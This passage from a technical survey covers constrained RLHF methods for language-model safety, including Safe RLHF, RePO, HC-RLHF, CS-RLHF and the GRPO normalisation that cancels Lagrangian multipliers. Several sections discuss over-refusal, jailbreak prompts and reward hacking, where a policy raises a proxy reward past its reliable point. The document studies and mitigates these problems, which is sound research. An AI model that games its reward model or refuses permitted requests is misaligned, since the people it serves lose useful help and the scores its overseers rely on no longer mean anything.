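The counterfactual could also be the reference model's reply. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several replies to each prompt from that model, averaged their reward-model scores, and subtracted the average from the score of each response during PPO. On a set of prompts about harmlessness, with human-assisted judging, this method won 32% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, lost 15% and tied the rest.

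Shen and colleagues compare general reward and don't floor the difference, so their method is not a harm penalty. They subtract the same amount from every response to a prompt, which doesn't change which response scores highest. In GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean, this subtraction would cancel out. A floor changes the ranking because it gives every response less harmful than the reference the same penalty of zero.

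With several reference replies, the measured harm also depends on whether we average or floor first. Suppose half of the references have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 0.8. A response with a cost of 0.5 is 0.1 above their average, so averaging first gives a harm of 0.1. Flooring each difference at zero first gives 0.5 for half of the references and 0 for the other half, which averages to 0.25.

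The default could also be what the user would have found without the model. Straitouri and colleagues use a similar default, in which the expert works without the software. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5 comes close to this default. The policy's test is whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action" (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). For example, it permits a broad overview of commonly known car-theft methods, but not targeted help with a theft.

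In OpenAI's training, one model scores how well a response complies with the written policy, and another scores its helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, not a difference from a default. The policy requires a refusal when the user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

### One request under four defaults

Yuan and colleagues discuss a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It could come from someone who runs firework displays or from someone building a weapon. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, general safety guidance has 0.5 and 0.1, and a refusal has 0.1 and 0. Suppose also that public manuals provide information with a cost of 0.4. These are invented numbers, but they show how much depends on the default:

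| Default | Penalty for full answer | Penalty for general guidance | Highest-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.1 | Full answer if $\lambda < 0.8$, guidance up to $\lambda = 4$, then refusal |
| Reference model that always answers fully | 0 | 0 | Full answer for any $\lambda$ |
| Reference model that answers fully half the time and otherwise refuses | 0.3 | 0.05 | Full answer if $\lambda < 1.6$, guidance up to $\lambda = 8$, then refusal |
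| Public manuals | 0.2 | 0 | Full answer if $\lambda < 2$, then guidance |

If harm is measured against a refusal as the default, a large enough multiplier makes refusing the best response, which can lead to over-refusal. The general guidance has no penalty when the default is public manuals instead, so no multiplier can make refusing better than giving that guidance.

A reference model can also make the penalty depend on how a request is worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one version of the request for ignition specifications but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. If o3 were the reference model, the same full answer would receive no penalty under the first wording and the full penalty under the second.

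The default based on public information is the hardest to estimate. An expert and a beginner would find different information, and collecting scattered facts in one place can help someone cause harm. The default also changes if another company's model answers the request, because the information is then available elsewhere and the penalty shrinks. Two developers could each use the other's model as the default, and then neither model would be penalised. Similarly, under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, a theft counts as harmless if another thief was about to commit it.

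### Replaying the choice of tokens

Vaskov and colleagues held friction and disturbances fixed. The closest equivalent inside a language model is the random choice of each token. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, make this choice repeatable with a standard sampling method, the Gumbel-Max trick. For each possible token $i$, the sampler draws a random number $u_i$ from a Gumbel distribution and selects the token with the largest value of

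$$\log p_i + u_i$$

Reusing the same $u_i$ with different probabilities $p_i$ gives the counterfactual token. The program can regenerate the noise later with little extra memory by storing the state of the random-number generator at each position. A replay that starts partway through a response needs the stored state for that position, because restarting from the original seed would apply the noise to the wrong positions. For existing text without stored noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise values that could have produced it.

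The method tends to keep the original token. Suppose a model selected token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the replay selects A again. Chatzi and colleagues note that this stability is not guaranteed when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as it does in many systems.

Other samplers produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose the trained model complies with a request 60% of the time and the default model 50% of the time, and treat each response as a single choice. With Gumbel-Max noise, the trained model complies where the default would have refused in 10% of cases. With independent noise the figure is 30%, and with opposing noise it can reach 50%. The developer chooses the sampler, so this percentage is known, unlike the correlation between a patient's outcomes. But the choice is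 arbitrary, because users would see the same behaviour from each model in all three cases. The chance events that matter for harm are the user's intentions, skills and later actions, which are not part of the sampler's noise.

Replaying the noise also doesn't account for what the tokens mean. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again and confront the lion, although its original choice was cautious.

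The proposed remedy is to describe each action by an abstract feature, such as caution or courage, and reason about the feature instead of the token. The method uses the observed feature to infer the hidden chance events, predicts the feature in the new situation, and then finds actions that match the prediction. It needs only samples from the model, but many of them.

In one experiment, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2-XL to write biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with abstract counterfactuals and in 40% with token-level ones. In a similar test on the emotion expressed in a text, the rates were 2% and 32%. Abstract counterfactuals did better partly because the tests measured the same feature that the method tries to preserve.

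A harm penalty needs a carefully chosen feature. Pona and colleagues use physical harm as a feature in one of their text games. If a developer did the same when replaying a default model, a harmful response would make a harmful default reply more likely. The difference in harm between the two would shrink, making the penalty too small for the responses it should discourage. A safer feature would describe the situation rather than the harm, such as how the model interpreted an ambiguous request.

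### The nearest methods in language-model training

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a counterfactual harm penalty. Li and colleagues suggest that their adjusted outcomes could be used with other reinforcement-learning algorithms, but they tested only fitted Q-iteration.

Some language-model methods use "counterfactual" in a different sense. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026), a model critiques steps in its mathematical reasoning that might be wrong and writes alternative solutions. GRPO then trains the model on how the solutions compare. The alternatives are other attempts at the same problem, and the method uses no default policy or measure of harm. With two critiques per problem, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on school-level word problems rose from 33.1% to 35.8%.

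A method from September 2026 is closer in form, because it puts a counterfactual signal for each token into clipped PPO. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, train a student model to imitate a teacher model on text that the student writes. The prompts contain several requirements at once, such as a word limit, a tone and a citation format. The teacher computes the probability of each student token with all the requirements in the prompt, and again with each one removed. For requirement $i$ and token $t$, the signal is

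$$\delta_i(t) = \log P(\text{token } t \mid \text{all requirements}) - \log P(\text{token } t \mid \text{all except } i)$$

Zheng and colleagues sum the signals for all requirements, limit the sum to between −5 and 5, double the result, and add it to the usual reward for imitating the teacher. This limit is separate from PPO's ratio clip, which they set to $\epsilon = 0.2$. Because the student's text stays fixed and only the prompt changes, the method needs no replay or assumption about the sampler.

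A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 51.4% on seven tests of following instructions, compared with 47.6% for ordinary distillation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 64.3%, compared with 61.9%. Zheng and colleagues mention safety policies as one kind of requirement a prompt may contain, but these tests don't measure harm.

A developer could adapt the signal by including a safety rule among the requirements. Suppose the rule forbids operational details, and the teacher gives one such detail a probability of 0.02 with the rule and 0.2 without it. The signal is then about −2.3, which lowers the token's reward by 4.6. But the signal measures how much the rule changes the teacher's probabilities, not how much worse off anyone would be, and it is zero if the rule doesn't change them. The signals for different requirements are also added together, so if the prompt also requests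 a specific answer and this makes the same token ten times as likely, the two signals cancel and the penalty disappears.

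## Language models trained with separate reward and cost models

Constrained training for language models usually scores each response with a cost model and makes no comparison with a default. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. It supplements the usual reward model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a cost model trained on separate judgements about harm.

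### Separate labels and a meaningful zero

If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. To choose the better response overall, a person has to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness, and people weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had workers label each response as safe or unsafe, then rank the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm.

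Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The gain is modest, but in spot checks the researchers also agreed more often with the separate labels (at least 90%) than with the overall ones (under 80%).

The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_h$ is more harmful than $y_l$, its training loss is

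$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term has the same form as a reward model's loss and depends only on differences. The other two fix the zero point by pushing unsafe responses above it and safe ones below it. Roughly speaking, $\sigma(C)$ is the probability that a response is unsafe, so a cost of 0 means even odds, 3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%.

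In the version of the paper published in 2024, Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms. It matched 55.4% of the safety labels, while the full cost model matched 95.6%. The ranking-only model's scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

### The constraint and the clipped losses

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every prompt and every response the model might give. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The threshold $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds.

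The multiplier changes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C - d)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also means that if $\lambda$ shrinks during a long run of safe answers, it recovers slowly when harmful answers return. With the first round's learning rate of 0.01 and a steady excess cost of 2, $\lambda$ takes about 25 updates to rise from 1 to 2 and about 450 to rise from 0.1 to 1.

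Safe RLHF also splits the reference-model penalty between the two signals. If $k_t$ is the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference model at a token, the reward loses $\frac{\beta}{2}k_t$ and the cost gains $\frac{\beta}{2}k_t$. The combined signal is then

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

so the weight on drift stays at $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier does. With the whole penalty in the reward, the weight would be $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. For $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these experiments, a multiplier of 9 would reduce it to 0.01 instead of leaving it at 0.05.

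The appendix defines separate clipped losses for reward and cost, both with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It takes a minimum in both, but the cost loss needs a maximum. The training code may not have followed the printed formula. OmniSafe, which several of the same researchers helped write, combines the advantages before clipping once, and similar code would not contain this error.

### Three rounds of training

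Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. Each round's final model became the reference model for the next, so the third round's drift penalty was based on distance from the second round's model rather than from the original Alpaca.

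Workers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Dai and colleagues also had people compare the models' responses and converted the results to Elo ratings. The final model scored 238 points higher than Alpaca for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness, which correspond to win rates of about 80% and 89%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 268 for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

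These improvements are large, but they can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the prompts, labels and scoring models also changed between rounds. Two narrower tests give better evidence about the design. Ordinary PPO on a single overall preference made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Using a safety classifier's output as the cost, without the rankings, also improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF.

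A further test compared Safe RLHF with the fixed mixture $R - \nu C$ for seven values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still improved on Alpaca less than Safe RLHF did.

That result needs explaining because, with exact optimisation, the constrained solution also maximises a fixed mixture whose weight equals the final multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried no weight between 2 and 5, so they may have missed the best one. Changing the multiplier during training also changes how the policy develops, which can affect the result when training stops well short of the optimum. The experiment shows that the multiplier removed the need to search over weights, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed weight could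 do as well.

Later work has mostly kept the separate scoring models and changed the constraint or the update. Li, Ju and Shroff set one main objective and a minimum score for each of several other preferences, and use an optimistic update that reduces oscillation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text, where the accompanying image can make a harmless-looking question dangerous. It also uses separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, with safety labels graded by severity.

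### Safe replies that pay for harmful ones

Safe RLHF's cost can fall far below zero, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example with two prompts, one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero although half of its responses are unsafe.

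Lowering the threshold helps only to a degree, because safe responses can still offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose 70% of a model's responses are safe, with a cost of −10, and 30% are harmful, with a cost of 5. The average is −5.5, below the threshold of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. The model could lower its average further by making its refusals more emphatic, without changing any harmful answers.

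Peng and colleagues showed that this can happen in training. They took a model whose average cost was below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the constraint on average cost did not make it safer, because the model already satisfied the constraint.

### Penalising each harmful reply

Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), floors the cost of each response at zero before averaging:

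$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda \max(0,\,C)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The model with 30% harmful responses now has an average penalty of 1.5 instead of a credit of 5.5. The penalty stays above zero as long as any responses are harmful, no matter how many are safe. The floor also removes any gain from making a safe response safer.

In practice, RePO splits each batch by the cost model's score. Responses with a cost of zero or less contribute only their clipped reward term. The others contribute the clipped reward minus $\lambda$ times the clipped cost, all divided by $1+\lambda$. (Peng and colleagues print a minimum in the cost term, as Dai and colleagues do.) The cost term therefore doesn't reward a safe refusal. If a refusal scores badly on helpfulness, the update from that sample lowers its probability, even when the request is dangerous. Refusals become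 more likely only if the penalty lowers the probability of harmful answers by more.

After each batch, the weight $\lambda$ rises by a multiple of the average floored cost, up to a maximum. The floored cost is never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls. A language model gives almost every possible response some probability, so the measured harm is unlikely to stay at exactly zero, and $\lambda$ may reach its maximum in a long run.

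Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model rated safe and, for a different set of prompts, the share that GPT-4 rated safe.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
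| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows compensation clearly, because its average cost is almost 7 below zero even though 23% of its responses are unsafe. The Llama comparison is also fairer than the Alpaca one, because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves but used the developers' released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca. The cost model's figures may overstate every method's safety, since the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4's figures are much lower but show a similar lead for RePO.

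A per-response penalty requires a more accurate cost model than a penalty on the average cost. The model's errors can partly cancel in an average, but RePO penalises every harmless answer that the cost model wrongly scores above zero, and the weight on those mistakes only increases.

### A statistical test before release

A batch gives only an estimate of average cost, so a model can meet the threshold in training by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model with a deliberately pessimistic constraint and then tests it on prompts kept out of training.

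During training, the average cost $\bar C$ plus a multiple of its standard deviation $s_C$ must stay below the threshold $\tau$:

$$\bar C + K s_C \le \tau$$

The number $K$ grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the sizes of the batch and the test set. After training, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost over $m$ test responses,

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}$$

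where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$, which the developers choose. The proof treats the sample average as normally distributed, a reasonable approximation for large test sets.

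This guarantee concerns the average cost, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. For the model with 30% harmful responses, the costs have a standard deviation of 6.9. With 4,000 test responses and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about −5.4, so the model easily passes with a threshold of zero. The training constraint is stricter because it penalises spread. With batches of 64, the settings that Chittepu and colleagues recommend make $K$ about 0.69, which gives −0.8, so the model still passes.

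The threshold's meaning is uncertain because the HC-RLHF cost model is trained only on rankings. Adding 5 to all of its scores would leave its training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Dai and colleagues had already found that a ranking-only model could not separate safe from unsafe responses. The certificate can therefore be valid for the scores but give little information about how many answers are harmful.

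The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will have the same mix as those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may shift as people rephrase requests to evade detection. Testing several candidates also weakens the guarantee. If developers train five unsafe candidates and test each on fresh prompts with $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 41%.

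By its own criterion, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 small training runs with $\delta = 0.1$. The runs resampled the same data, so they were not independent. If they had been, 30 runs would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. In one run at each of five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

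Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, with GPT-4 judging responses to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 46% of the comparisons for harmlessness and lost 29%. For helpfulness, it won 55% and lost 30%. Both methods used the ranking-only cost model, so this version of Safe RLHF lacked the safety-label terms that its designers considered essential. HC-RLHF also trains with an unclipped policy-gradient method instead of PPO, so its results don't show how a pessimistic constraint interacts with clipping.

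### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only when average cost exceeds the threshold. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R - \lambda\max(0,\ J_C - d)$$

This is an exact penalty of the kind P3O uses. It applies the floor after averaging, whereas RePO applies it before. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety only in expectation, and they argue that a constraint on every sample would make training brittle.

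Their cost model gives each response a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, which limits how much a very safe response can lower the average. Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. If 30% of responses score close to 1 and the rest close to 0, the average is about 0.3, which incurs no penalty at a threshold of 0.5.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem that if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under the penalised objective has an average cost of at most $d + \varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the constrained solution has a non-negative expected reward. Reward-model scores can be negative, and without that assumption $\lambda$ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

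With realistic numbers, the bound may be too loose to rule anything out. Pandit and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 20$. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the corrected theorem allows the average cost to exceed the threshold by $10/20 = 0.5$. With a threshold of 0.5, the average cost could therefore be 1, the highest possible. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, which PPO is not guaranteed to find, and it assumes the cost model's scores are correct.

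The theorem does not cover jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) unless they are part of the prompt distribution. The training loss in the appendix has the wrong sign on the cost term, so implementing it as printed would raise cost. The gradient in the main text has the correct sign.

A separate guarantee applies when the model is in use, where the system samples several responses and picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for cost above the threshold. If at least one sample is safe and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen response's cost exceeds the threshold by at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee covers individual responses, but only as the cost model scores them. On 80 prompts with ten samples each, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen CS-RLHF responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

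### The retrained cost model

Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals. They then fine-tuned their own cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with alarming words in them. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Safe RLHF's cost model marked 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe. A CS-RLHF cost model trained on the Safe RLHF data marked 22 of them as unsafe and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe responses. But Dai and colleagues measured accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their Safe RLHF cost models, compared with 57.8% in this test, so a difference in threshold or model version may explain part of the gap.

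Pandit and colleagues attribute the cost model's sensitivity to keywords to the ranking term in its loss. A set of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example with five responses, a safe response gets a cost of about +0.1, on the unsafe side. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. Recalculating the example with one label per comparison gives a cost of −0.45, on the safe side. The model may still be sensitive to keywords, but this argument does not explain why.

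In the most informative experiment, Pandit and colleagues varied the cost model and the objective separately and trained a policy for each combination. They tested each policy on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, human | Safe and helpful, human | Safe, WildGuard |
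|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the objective alone raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points, and changing the cost model alone raised it by 14. Making both changes raised it by 34.5 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. A penalty that switches on at a threshold probably benefits more from a cost model that places responses on the correct side of that threshold.

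The results favour both changes, with two reservations. The new cost model's data include 200 prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench, which may give it an advantage on this test. Also, with the penalty fixed at $\lambda = 20$ and no division by $1+\lambda$, cost dominates the update whenever a batch exceeds the threshold, so the gain may come from the size of the weight as much as from its form. The size clearly matters, because at $\lambda = 30$ every response fell in the safe region but many were much less helpful.

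### Limits on the reward itself

Constraints can also limit reward hacking. Researchers often study reward hacking by replacing human judges with a much larger "gold" reward model, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. They can then find the point after which more training raises the ordinary reward model's score but not the gold model's.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, turned that point into a constraint. They worked with a reward made of several components and gave each one a target at the level where further optimisation stops helping, which they call a proxy point. The policy then has to reach the targets while staying close to the reference model. With one multiplier $\mu_i$ per component, the objective has the form

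$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,(J_i - \theta_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the expected score on component $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its target. A multiplier rises while its component is below the target and falls once the component has passed it. Suppose a model's fluency score is useful up to 0.6 and its relevance score up to 0.8. A fixed mixture may keep raising fluency to 0.9 because fluency is easy to improve. With separate multipliers, the incentive to raise fluency fades at about 0.6 while relevance continues to improve.

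In Safe RLHF, the threshold reflects a decision about how much harm is acceptable. The threshold here is a proxy point, the measured point at which a scorer stops being reliable, and it may change if developers retrain the reward model or start from a different policy.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reran the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model in place of several rule-based rewards. To find the proxy point, the researchers trained PPO policies without a reference-model penalty and plotted their rewards against a gold model's scores. They repeated this several times and used the most conservative point. This requires several full training runs and a trusted gold model before the constrained run can begin. Using the most conservative point also gives up some real improvement whenever the reward model would have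 stayed reliable for longer.

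## Safety thresholds in group-relative training

Safe RLHF trains with PPO. If GRPO enforces a harm threshold only by subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from each response's reward, the multiplier $\lambda$ can cancel out of the update, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

### How the multiplier cancels

Suppose a model gives four responses to a harmful request, with harm scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The basic reward for such a response is 1 minus its harm score $h$. With the safety penalty, the reward becomes

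$$r = 1 - h - \lambda h = 1 - (1+\lambda)h$$

| Harm score | Reward, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Reward, $\lambda = 3$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.45 | −0.2 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.0 | −0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.34 | −1.8 | −1.34 |

Raising the multiplier from 0 to 3 makes every difference between rewards four times as large. It also makes the standard deviation four times as large, 0.89 instead of 0.22, so the advantages stay the same. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, derived the cancellation for any set of harm scores with mean $\bar h$ and standard deviation $s_h$:

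$$A_i = \frac{-(1+\lambda)(h_i - \bar h)}{(1+\lambda)\,s_h} = -\frac{h_i - \bar h}{s_h}$$

In a Lagrangian method, a larger multiplier should give harmful requests more weight relative to benign requests and to the penalty on drift from the reference model. Here, the multiplier does not change how much the responses to a harmful request influence the update. While the harm rate is above the threshold, the multiplier rises after every batch, but the training pressure against harm does not increase. A developer who monitors only the multiplier could mistake its rise for strong enforcement.

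The same problem affects Safety-GRPO, which *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proposes for keeping a model close to its reference while meeting limits on average cost. GRPO standardises the reward, $-\lambda c$, so with a single constraint any positive $\lambda$ cancels. The multiplier is meant to set how far the policy moves away from the reference model, but in this case it can only switch the safety signal on or off. With several constraints, the ratios between the multipliers do not cancel. The paper does not discuss the cancellation, and its experiments cover other algorithms from the same framework.

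### One denominator for reward and cost

The multiplier cancels completely only when reward and cost measure the same thing. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* analyses the general case. Let $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ be a response's reward and cost after standardising each within the group. If the developers combine reward and cost before standardising, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C$$

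where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of reward and cost, and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined signal $R - \lambda C$. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on $\lambda$, changing the multiplier also changes the weight on the reward. With several constraints, it changes the weights on all the others too.

Suppose that in one group the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the costs have one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated:

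| $\lambda$ | Weight on standardised reward | Weight on standardised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Even a small multiplier gives the cost a large weight, because the costs vary more than the rewards. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 then barely increases the weight on cost and mostly reduces the weight on reward.

The shared denominator can also undo a low weight on reward. Suppose the weights are 0.01 for reward and 0.99 for cost, and every response in a group has the same cost. The cost disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Only the reward term is left, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its 0.01 weight. GRPO therefore trains the policy on any such group as if there were no constraint.

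For a single prompt, though, combining first still gives an update in the direction of the Lagrangian's gradient, because the division changes only the update's length. The distortion comes from averaging over prompts. A prompt whose responses have harm scores from 0.1 to 0.7 counts no more than one whose scores run from 0.01 to 0.07.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related loss of information with ordinary rewards. Suppose a model gives two responses, and each response can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

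### Standardising reward and cost separately

The remedy in the Constrained GRPO paper is to standardise each component within the group before applying the weights:

$$A = w_R Z_R - \sum_k w_k Z_{C_k}$$

The weights add up to 1, as they do when PPO-Lagrangian divides by $1+\lambda$, so raising one still lowers the others. But the spread of the scores no longer changes the weights. In the example where all costs are equal, a reward weight of 0.01 stays at 0.01.

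Standardising reward and cost separately does not preserve the original Lagrangian objective, as the paper acknowledges, because the trade-off between them then varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the two terms have equal weights. If a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and its costs 0.5, one unit of cost offsets 0.2 units of reward. If another prompt has the same reward deviation but a cost deviation of 0.05, one unit of cost offsets 2 units of reward. The penalty per unit of cost is ten times as large for the second prompt, even though its responses differ less in harm.

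For costs of 0 or 1, the change in the objective has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, studied answers marked right or wrong, and the same algebra applies to responses marked harmful or harmless. If $k$ of $G$ responses are harmful, the standardised update has size

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

times the difference between the average gradient directions of the harmful and harmless responses. With large groups, this amounts to reducing the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability of a harmful response, instead of the average of $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$. Cutting harm by one percentage point on a prompt that rarely produces it therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same cut on a prompt that produces it half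 the time. The multiplier still responds to the plain average of $p$, so the threshold limits one quantity while the policy update reduces a slightly different one.

A version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO avoids both distortions by subtracting the mean and leaving out the division. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that the division acts as an adaptive step size, so removing it can slow or destabilise learning. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools, the version without the division matched standard GRPO's gains in correctness but never learned the required output format. Their own method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately and then rescales the sum over the whole batch. It did better on both correctness and format.

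Even when rewards are scaled separately, their weights may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on the easiest reward regardless of the weights. Giving the easy reward only when the response also met a target on the harder one worked better than using a larger weight.

### Gridworld, driving and mathematics

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares the two orders in experiments. In the simplest experiment, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and its battery loses 5% of its charge with each step unless the agent stops to recharge. The thresholds allowed a rate of 0.01 each for stepping on lava and for letting the battery fall below 10%. Each method trained for 512,000 episodes, with five random seeds.

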